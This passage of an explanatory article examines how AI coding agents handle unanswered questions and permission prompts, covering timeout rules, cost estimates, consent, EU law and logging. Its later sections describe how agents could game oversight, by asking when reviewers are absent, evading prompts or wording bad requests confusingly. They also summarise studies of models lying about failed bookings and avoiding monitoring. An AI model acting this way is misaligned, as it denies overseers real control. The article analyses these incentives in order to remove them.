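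Anthropic reversed the default two days later. According to its notes for version 2.1.200, questions no longer continue automatically unless the user turns on a timer of 60 seconds, five minutes or ten minutes. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) adds that the timer submits whatever the user has selected so far, even if that is nothing, instead of choosing the option Claude marked "Recommended".

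Who can set a timer also matters. According to Anthropic's settings reference, only users and their organisation's administrators can turn on the timer for questions. Before version 2.1.290, however, files in a downloaded project could change a timer on some other unanswered dialogs, so a stranger who published code could have influenced how long the people who downloaded it had to reply.

### Codex's optional timer

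In Codex, a model that asks the user a question can attach a time limit to it. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation, which says the program showing the question may then resolve it when the time is up. A company that sells tools for agents wrote this guide under the pen name Mercer, for people who found that Codex's questions disappeared after 60 seconds and Codex chose an answer itself.

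As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI offered no setting to turn this off, although users had asked for one. Mercer suggests telling Codex in writing never to set a time limit. Some users found that this worked, but others found that the limit could still appear, so the guide also provides a short script that deletes the limit before the question reaches the screen.

OpenAI may have changed this since. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.3 & alpha.4* (2026) describes test versions from early September in which the ordinary question tool halts the agent until a reply arrives, but it does not mention the time limit. Someone who depends on Codex to wait can check this with Mercer's test, by having Codex ask which of two harmless files to read and leaving the question unanswered for 75 seconds.

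### What the agent receives when time runs out

Developers have several timeout rules to choose from, and the agent's next step depends partly on what the software reports to it.

| Rule | Example | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Questions in Claude Code since 2.1.200 and in Cursor since 3.10 | Nothing until the person replies |
| Deny | Dialogs that Claude Code forwards to a remote device, which it cancels at a deadline | Anthropic's settings reference does not specify |
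| Take the preselected option | Questions in Claude Code with the optional timer | The options selected so far, or an empty selection |
| Let the agent judge | Cursor's false skips, by accident | A report that the user skipped, and an instruction to continue |
| Pass to another person | Claude Code, if a company sets it to alert colleagues by email or Slack | Nothing until somebody replies |

Waiting is the simplest rule, but a program can't always keep running until someone replies. Anthropic therefore lets developers save the session, shut the program down and resume when the answer arrives.

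A denial works better if it includes the true reason. An agent that receives "nobody replied" can look for a harmless alternative and ask again later. If it receives "the user rejected this", it may abandon a plan that the user would have liked. For payments, developers can make it impossible to confuse silence with approval. OpenAI's *Notes de la versió* (2026) describe a wallet in which users review the merchant, items and total, then authorise each purchase with their face or fingerprint.

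An option that a user selected but never submitted is poor evidence of what they want. They may have clicked the first option to read its description, then left to ask a colleague about the second. The agent can avoid guessing by passing the request to another person, provided that person has the knowledge and authority to decide.

Some developers have a second agent decide in place of a person, without waiting for a timeout. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the version OpenAI built for Codex. Their illustration starts with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside a sandbox and need no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person. The second agent approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and only three requests reached a person.

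The second agent makes mistakes too. On artificial test cases, it blocked 90.3% of actions that overstepped an agent's instructions, and testers misled it into approving some commands. Using a second agent also doesn't settle what Codex should do if nobody answers the remaining three requests.

### The cost of going ahead

An agent can compare the expected harm from going ahead with the harm from waiting. Suppose it has announced an action, nobody has objected, and the chance that the action is unacceptable is 6.4%, as in the earlier example of a reviewer who is watching half the time. If an unacceptable action would do 100 units of harm, the expected harm from going ahead is 0.064 × 100, or 6.4 units. If it would do 10 units, the expected harm is 0.64 units.

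Suppose waiting for a reply loses 5 units of value by delaying work. The agent should then wait in the first case and go ahead in the second. Waiting and going ahead are equally bad when the possible harm is about 78 units.

The 6.4% applies only if the reviewer knew the agent would go ahead unless they objected. After an ignored permission prompt, the agent should use the original 10%. The losses from going ahead then rise to 10 and 1, and the break-even point falls to 50.

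These estimates are too rough to settle close cases. With 100 units of harm, the decision changes if the true chance is 4% instead of 6.4%. But if the harm could be 10,000 units, waiting is better by a wide margin even at a 1% chance. Anthropic's severity scale could help with such estimates. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

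Waiting can also be more dangerous than acting, for example when a disk is filling up and a hospital's booking system will fail within the hour. The agent should still choose the mildest action that delays the failure. It should pause the job that is filling the disk rather than delete old records to make room.

### Ways to make waiting cheaper

Going ahead and waiting are rarely the only options. For an action that could do 100 units of harm, some alternatives cost less than either:

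| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Go ahead | 0.064 × 100 | 6.4 |
| Wait | | 5.0 |
| Send a reminder, then wait | 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 | 3.1 |
| Make a backup, then go ahead | 1 + 0.064 × 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Do other work while waiting | 5 × 2/8 | 1.25 |

The annoyance of the reminder counts as a loss of 0.5. The reminder has a 60% chance of producing a quick reply, which limits the loss from delay to 1. Otherwise, the agent waits as before. A reminder is most useful when it reaches the person through a different channel, since someone who has left their desk won't see a second message on the same screen.

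Making the backup counts as a loss of 1, and a working backup reduces the harm from 100 to 10. If the backup fails 5% of the time, the average harm is 14.5. Many actions have no equivalent of a backup. An agent can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again. Being able to undo an action also doesn't give an agent permission to take it, so the 1.9 is a reason to prefer the backup only where the agent has the authority to go ahead.

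The last option assumes that six of the next eight hours of work don't depend on the answer, so the agent loses only two. Daniel Vaughan describes a Codex tool designed for this. The agent sends its questions, receives an immediate acknowledgement and keeps working, and the answers arrive in a later turn. In Vaughan's example, an agent reorganising login code asks whether the documentation is for internal or public readers. It edits the code in the meantime and writes the documentation once it has the answer. Vaughan advises against using the tool when the entire next step depends on the answer. If the agent misjudges which work is independent, it may have to redo some of that work.

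Collecting questions can also change whether an agent should guess or wait. Guessing at one minor question carries a loss of 0.64, compared with 5 for waiting. But if the person will answer everything when they return, a single wait resolves eight such questions, while guessing at all eight carries a loss of 5.12. Agents can avoid some stalls by rereading their instructions, since the user has often already stated the answer.

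All these figures are based on the assumption that the reviewer eventually gives the right answer. If the reviewer approved dangerous actions as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, waiting would prevent little of the harm. The total loss would be 5 from the delay plus 86.4% of 6.4, or about 10.5, which is more than the loss from going ahead at once.

An automatic check can do better in such cases. Anthropic's check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same test, which would reduce the expected harm from 6.4 to 0.7 without the delay. But the test measured whether the check detected danger. The check may not catch a safe command that builds something the user didn't want, so the agent still has reason to ask.

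### Consent and the cost of stalled work

The calculation leaves out whose decision it is. A neighbour who borrows a car without asking has done something wrong even if the owner didn't need it that day. On this view, an agent can't replace a person's permission with an estimate that they probably wouldn't mind. Mercer applies this principle to any decision about scope, permissions or destructive actions, and accepts that an unattended task may pause forever.

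Strict waiting also causes problems. In August, after Cursor had stopped skipping questions, a user reported in *Freezes on “Asking Questions” During Long Runs* that long sessions appeared to freeze. Staff replied that the agent was waiting for an answer. Someone who loses a night's work this way may switch off whatever stopped the agent.

Many people have switched off or weakened their permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules among Codex users inside OpenAI. They attribute the habit to frustration with constant approvals, though neither company shows how much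 of it comes from unanswered requests. Both companies were introducing an automatic replacement for the prompts.

If an agent waits for approval at every prompt and this leads 25 of 100 users to turn all the prompts off, those 25 have no check on the few commands that could destroy something. If the agent asked only about those commands, more users might leave the prompts on, and waiting would be less of a burden.

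People can also consent in advance. A user who turns on Claude Code's ten-minute timer has agreed that work can continue when questions go unanswered. Users of version 2.1.198 had not agreed to this, because nobody had told them about the timer. Mercer suggests a more specific instruction. If the user is away, the agent may take the narrowest option when it is only reading files, but must stop before it writes or deletes anything, sends messages, spends money or changes permissions. One person who replied to Thariq tells Claude when they are going to make dinner and what to do for the next two hours, and says this usually works.

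Advance consent covers only what the person had in mind. Someone who accepted default answers about file names has not approved the deletion of a customer table, even if the agent phrases the deletion as a multiple-choice question. A developer should therefore base the timeout rule on what could happen next, not on the type of dialog the agent used. The agent can reasonably continue when the choice is minor, the agent can undo it and the user has turned the timer on. If the action is irreversible, the agent should wait or take no action unless the person has already said what to do in an emergency.

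### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, a category that includes many of those used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or mark exams. A programming agent is not high-risk merely because it can run commands.

The EU AI Act requires companies that build high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

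Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, and it sets no timeout rule. A hiring system that continues after ten minutes of silence would not automatically break the law. But if the overseers were often absent and could not reverse the results, the company would struggle to argue that oversight was effective.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so an unanswered request has to count as a refusal. The Act allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where this requirement is disproportionate under the law.

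As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. A company should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

Under EU data protection law, a company that relies on someone's consent to use their personal data cannot treat silence, inactivity or pre-ticked boxes as consent.

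### A minimal log record

The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that use them must normally keep the logs for at least six months. Any agent that asks for approval needs a similar record, because the developer can't otherwise tell a false skip from a real one.

"Delivered" and "seen" should be separate times, since a request can reach a laptop that nobody opens. The outcome needs its own field. These examples show how the entries would differ:

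| Event | Delivered | Seen | Outcome | Next step chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user picks an option | 14:00:01 | 14:00:03 | Answered | User |
| The user presses "skip" | 14:00:01 | 14:00:03 | Skipped | Agent |
| The user types "I won't decide this, ask Priya" | 14:00:01 | 14:00:03 | Refused | User |
| The question stays on an unattended screen for ten minutes | 14:00:01 | Unknown | Timed out | Timeout rule |
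| The connection drops before the question arrives | – | – | Failed | Nobody; the agent asks again |

A rejected command counts as "answered". The label "seen" should be used carefully, because software can record that a question appeared in an active window but not that anyone read it. The record should also include the exact question, whether it was a clarifying question or a permission prompt, and what the agent did next.

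The last column prevents a timer's choice from being mistaken for a human preference. If Claude Code submits a half-finished form after five minutes, a developer who sees only the selected option might later train a model on it as if the user had chosen it. The record should also show how an answer was entered. Several people who replied to Thariq said that clicking the terminal window to bring it to the front could select or approve something by accident.

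Software should keep accepting answers after a timeout and log them as late. Late answers may let the agent correct its work, and they help the developer estimate how often the timeout rule led to the wrong action. Suppose 200 questions time out, people later answer 120 of them, and 18 of those answers contradict what the agent did. The agent's error rate on the 120 answered questions is 15%. Its rate on all 200 could be lower, because people are more likely to return to a question when they dislike what the agent did.

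## Can a system gain from not being answered?

An agent often decides whether, when and whom to ask for approval, and how to word the request, so its behaviour helps determine which answers it doesn't receive. If developers train the agent on task outcomes, training may favour ways of asking that avoid an answer.

This can happen even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Suppose it sends some requests at night by chance, and those tasks finish more often because a timer approves requests that no one answers. Training that rewards finished tasks will make night-time requests more common, as it would any habit that tends to come before a reward.

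### What each timeout rule rewards

Suppose an agent has 100 tasks and earns a point for each one it finishes. Every task involves deleting files, which requires approval. A reviewer who reads the requests would approve 70 and reject 30, so an agent that asks clearly during office hours earns 70 points.

If silence means yes, the agent can earn 100 points by asking at three in the morning. If silence means no, asking at night earns nothing, but the agent may find a way to avoid the prompt. For example, it could overwrite the files with blank ones if the software doesn't count that as deletion. If this works nine times in ten, the agent earns 90 points on average.

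A developer might instead drop unanswered cases from training and use the average score of the rest. Suppose the agent describes the 30 bad deletions so confusingly that the reviewer gives up on 20 of them. The reviewer then judges 80 requests and approves 70, which raises the average from 0.70 to 0.88.

| Treatment of an unanswered request | Points per counted task, asking clearly in office hours | What pays better | Points per counted task |
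|---|---|---|---|
| Silence means yes | 0.70 | Asking when nobody is there | 1.00 |
| Silence means no | 0.70 | Avoiding the request | 0.90 |
| Dropped from training | 0.70 | Making bad cases hard to judge | 0.88 |

Waiting indefinitely has much the same effect as treating silence as a no, since a task earns nothing while it waits. Under every rule, the extra points come from actions the reviewer would have rejected.

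### Rewards that the agent cannot see

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) provides a formal model of missing feedback. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of learning by trial and error. An agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number measuring how good the result was. In the monitored version, every action still has a reward, but a separate process called the monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent can sometimes influence the monitor, perhaps by asking someone to watch.

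They give the example of a household robot that gets negative feedback from its owner for spilling water. When the owner is out, the robot gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. The robot should not conclude that spilling water is harmless, or that it can avoid blame by damaging the sensors that monitor it.

A learner that treats an unseen reward as zero can make both mistakes. In another of their examples, an agent moves between three places, A, B and C, and can choose at each step whether to be monitored. A round trip between A and B includes one step that loses 10 points and one that earns 2. A round trip between B and C includes one step that loses 1 point and one that earns 1. If the agent turns monitoring off for the losing steps and counts them as zero, the worse trip looks better:

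| Round trip | True total | Apparent total |
|---|---|---|
| Between A and B | −8 | 2 |
| Between B and C | 0 | 1 |

Parisi and colleagues tested several simple learning programs on small grids, where a program lost 0.2 points for each monitored step and, in two of the three versions, 10 points for crossing certain squares. The program that counted unseen rewards as zero requested monitoring only where it would see a positive reward, and crossed the penalty squares unmonitored. Another program, which ignored steps with unseen rewards, learned to seek monitoring all the time, and in one version moved at random whenever monitoring was off.

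The program that succeeded on all three grids imputed each reward it couldn't see, using the average of the rewards it had seen for the same action in the same square. This works if the program eventually sees every reward often enough and the rewards it sees are typical. If the owner complained about spills but said nothing when the floor stayed dry, the robot's average for carrying water would be too low.

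Some rewards may never become visible to the agent. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* by Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling (2025) presents a method for this case that converges on the best behaviour available under worst-case assumptions about the unseen rewards. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* by Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) studies agents that apply what they learned under monitoring to situations without it.

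An agent can also remain ignorant because getting feedback lowers its reward. Many learning methods assume that an untried action is excellent until experience shows otherwise, which encourages the agent to try new things. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin nearby and a large one further away. The agent can see what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which carries a penalty. An agent that makes the optimistic assumption never pushes the button, so it keeps collecting the small coin because that one is closer, and never sees a reward that would correct its estimate.

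An agent that assumes its work is fine and loses points for interrupting people could get stuck in the same way. The proposed solution is to make the agent regularly try whatever it has tried least, even if that looks like a bad choice.

### When asking is worth it

An agent rewarded for finishing tasks gains by avoiding a "no", but one designed to serve the reviewer's interests can gain from hearing it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act at once, propose an action to a person and wait, or switch itself off. The person knows how good the action would be for them, but the robot is uncertain.

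Suppose a robot's action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 points to a person and a 10% chance of being worth −40. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person allows only good actions, the average is 9 points, so the robot does best by waiting.

This benefit disappears if the person's response is unrelated to the action's value. If someone approves 97% of proposals at random, waiting is worth 4.85 points, slightly less than acting at once. If the person approved 97% of good actions and, like Anthropic's paid testers, 86.4% of bad ones, waiting would be worth 5.27, barely more than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017)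 extends the model to any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The original game assumes that the person always responds. Suppose they respond only some of the time, and silence blocks the action. Waiting is then worth 9 points multiplied by the response rate, so it beats acting at once only if the person responds more than 56% of the time. If silence allows the action, waiting is worth between 5 and 9 points, so the robot never does worse by asking and has an incentive to ask while the person is there.

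So a rule that silence means no can give even a well-designed agent a reason to bypass people who rarely answer. That reason disappears when the possible harm is large enough. If the bad outcome meant losing 100 points instead of 40, acting at once would lose 1 point on average, and the robot should wait no matter how rarely the person responds.

### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

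Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. In their main example, an agent has code for deleting files on someone's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows only whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely:

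| Computer | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without revealing the type of code, someone with version 1.0 should refuse, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative. Someone with version 2.0 should agree. The average payoff across the four cases is (5 − 1) ÷ 4, or 1 point.

The agent can do better by running legacy code without asking and asking only about modern code. The four cases are then worth +3, −1, 0 and +5, an average of 1.75. Not asking about legacy code is the best policy even though the agent and the person have the same goal and the person is perfectly rational.

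If the agent could tell the person which type of code it had, the person could make the right choice in every case and the average would rise to 2 points. A fuller approval prompt would therefore remove the reason for bypassing the person in this example. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements, such as giving the person more information or letting the agent send a slightly wider range of messages, sometimes mean that the agent asks less often under the best policy.

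The analysis assumes that asking carries no penalty, that the game lasts one round and that both sides share a single payoff. It includes a warning that this payoff may leave out some of what the person cares about. An owner might reasonably want the agent to ask before it runs anything, even if that means losing three quarters of a point.

### What trained language models have learned

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. Through training, the model learned to make the failure hard to judge. It often said that the booking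 had succeeded, and at other times it suggested that the trip was a bad idea or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs. Some gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them, and others did not. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their character, and it encouraged only them while treating the rest appropriately. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably have missed the problem, and the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

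Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent these habits. Adding safety examples had little effect on the chatbot therapist, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the trained model from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. They did not test on real users, partly for ethical reasons, so the results don't show how often this would happen in a product.

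Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence from a much larger model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that did not include safety training, to find out whether the model had learned to do what its developers intended or what its *grader*, the automated process that scores its work, would reward. These usually produce the same behaviour, so the researchers separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another copy on documents in which these preferences were swapped.

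Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 40% of the time earlier in the training run and 87% of the time late in the run. The other copy's rate fell from 24% to 9%. The model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded. Højmark and colleagues argue that such models may behave badly when oversight is absent or flawed, because nothing then makes them behave as developers intended.

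Trained language models have learned to hide failures from simulated users, to single out users who reward bad advice, and to follow a grader's supposed preferences over their developers'. Simple programs in grid environments have learned to avoid monitoring. The result that an agent may do better by bypassing a less informed person comes only from theory. None of these studies trained a language model under a timeout rule, so the prediction that one would learn to ask at night is based on the incentives in the payoff table.

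### Good reasons to choose whom to ask

An agent that asks selectively may also be trying to get better answers. In *Proactive learning*, Donmez and Carbonell (2008) point out that the usual theory of active learning, where the system picks what people label, assumes a single labeler who always answers, is never wrong and charges no more for harder work. Their version allows for several labelers who charge different prices, some of whom make mistakes or don't respond.

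Suppose a chemist's answer is worth 10 points to the developer and a generalist's is worth 4. The chemist answers 30% of requests and the generalist answers all of them. If the developer subtracts 1 point for each request, asking the chemist is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1, or 2 points, while asking the generalist is worth 3. If the chemist answered half of the requests at a better time of day, asking them then would be worth 4 points, which would be a reason to go back to them.

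This approach suits questions with correct answers better than questions of taste. If a system learns to ask whoever responds most readily, the people who respond less will have even less influence on what it learns.

Asking less can also make each answer more accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image. The system tracks how many images it has already given the expert, because it models the expert's accuracy as rising briefly during a warm-up period and then falling with fatigue.

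One of their example curves starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and eventually falls to about 50%. On that curve, an expert who classified all 100 images in a session would get about 72 right. Suppose the AI has an 80% chance of being right on each image. If the expert classified only 40, they would get about 36 right and the AI would get 48 of the other 60, for a total of 84. Together they do better than either would alone because the expert stops before becoming too tired.

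The system outperformed earlier methods across several image datasets, but the experts' fatigue was simulated, with no recovery within a session. Real reviewers take breaks, and their accuracy may depend more on boredom or deadlines than on how many cases they have reviewed.

An agent that doesn't ask a reviewer because the reviewer is tired could look the same in a log as one that doesn't ask because it expects a rejection. The two differ in what their training rewards. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their system for correct final answers, which they could check, and set a minimum and a maximum for the expert's share of the work. An agent rewarded only for finishing tasks has no such reason to save its questions for when they will help most.

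### Removing the advantage

One remedy is to stop the agent from choosing when reviewers see its requests. The agent can submit a request at any time, but separate software delivers it at a random time during the reviewer's working hours. This removes the gain from asking at night, but it adds some delay, and urgent requests would need another route. Fixed delivery times are easier for reviewers to plan around, but an agent could learn to leave risky work until just after a check. Neither schedule helps if the agent never submits a request, so reviewers should also see a random sample of the actions it took without asking.

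Developers can also audit unanswered cases. In the earlier example, asking at night gains 30 points because a timer approves 30 bad deletions. Suppose auditors check a random tenth of these cases and subtract a penalty for each bad one they find. The penalty must exceed 10 points to make asking at night a net loss. If the auditors noticed bad actions as rarely as Anthropic's paid testers did, it would have to exceed about 74 points. Such large, rare penalties would make training erratic, so it is better to use careful auditors with access to the full record. In the booking task, for instance, an auditor could see the error that the user could not.

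Audits also help when developers would otherwise drop unanswered cases. If the reviewer gave up on 20 confusing requests, auditors could pick 5 of them at random, judge those, and count each result four times. Since all 20 were bad, the average would fall from 0.88 back to 0.70, and the system would gain nothing from the confusing descriptions.

Finally, developers can keep the timeout rule outside what training optimises. The agent shouldn't be able to set its own time limit, as the model can in Codex, and approval by timeout shouldn't count as success. Developers could give every timed-out request the average credit for requests of that kind, which is 0.7 points here. Asking about everything at night would then earn the same 70 points as asking during the day. But an agent that could predict the reviewer's answers could still ask about the 70 good deletions by day and the 30 bad ones at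 night, for 70 + 21 = 91 points, so average credit works only alongside audits or delivery times that the agent can't control.

A model that has learned to get high scores from its grader may treat the auditor as another grader and behave well wherever it expects an audit. Choosing cases to audit at random, after the agent has acted, makes audits harder to predict. The agent may still learn which kinds of harm auditors tend to miss, as the booking model did when it switched from lying to discouraging the trip.
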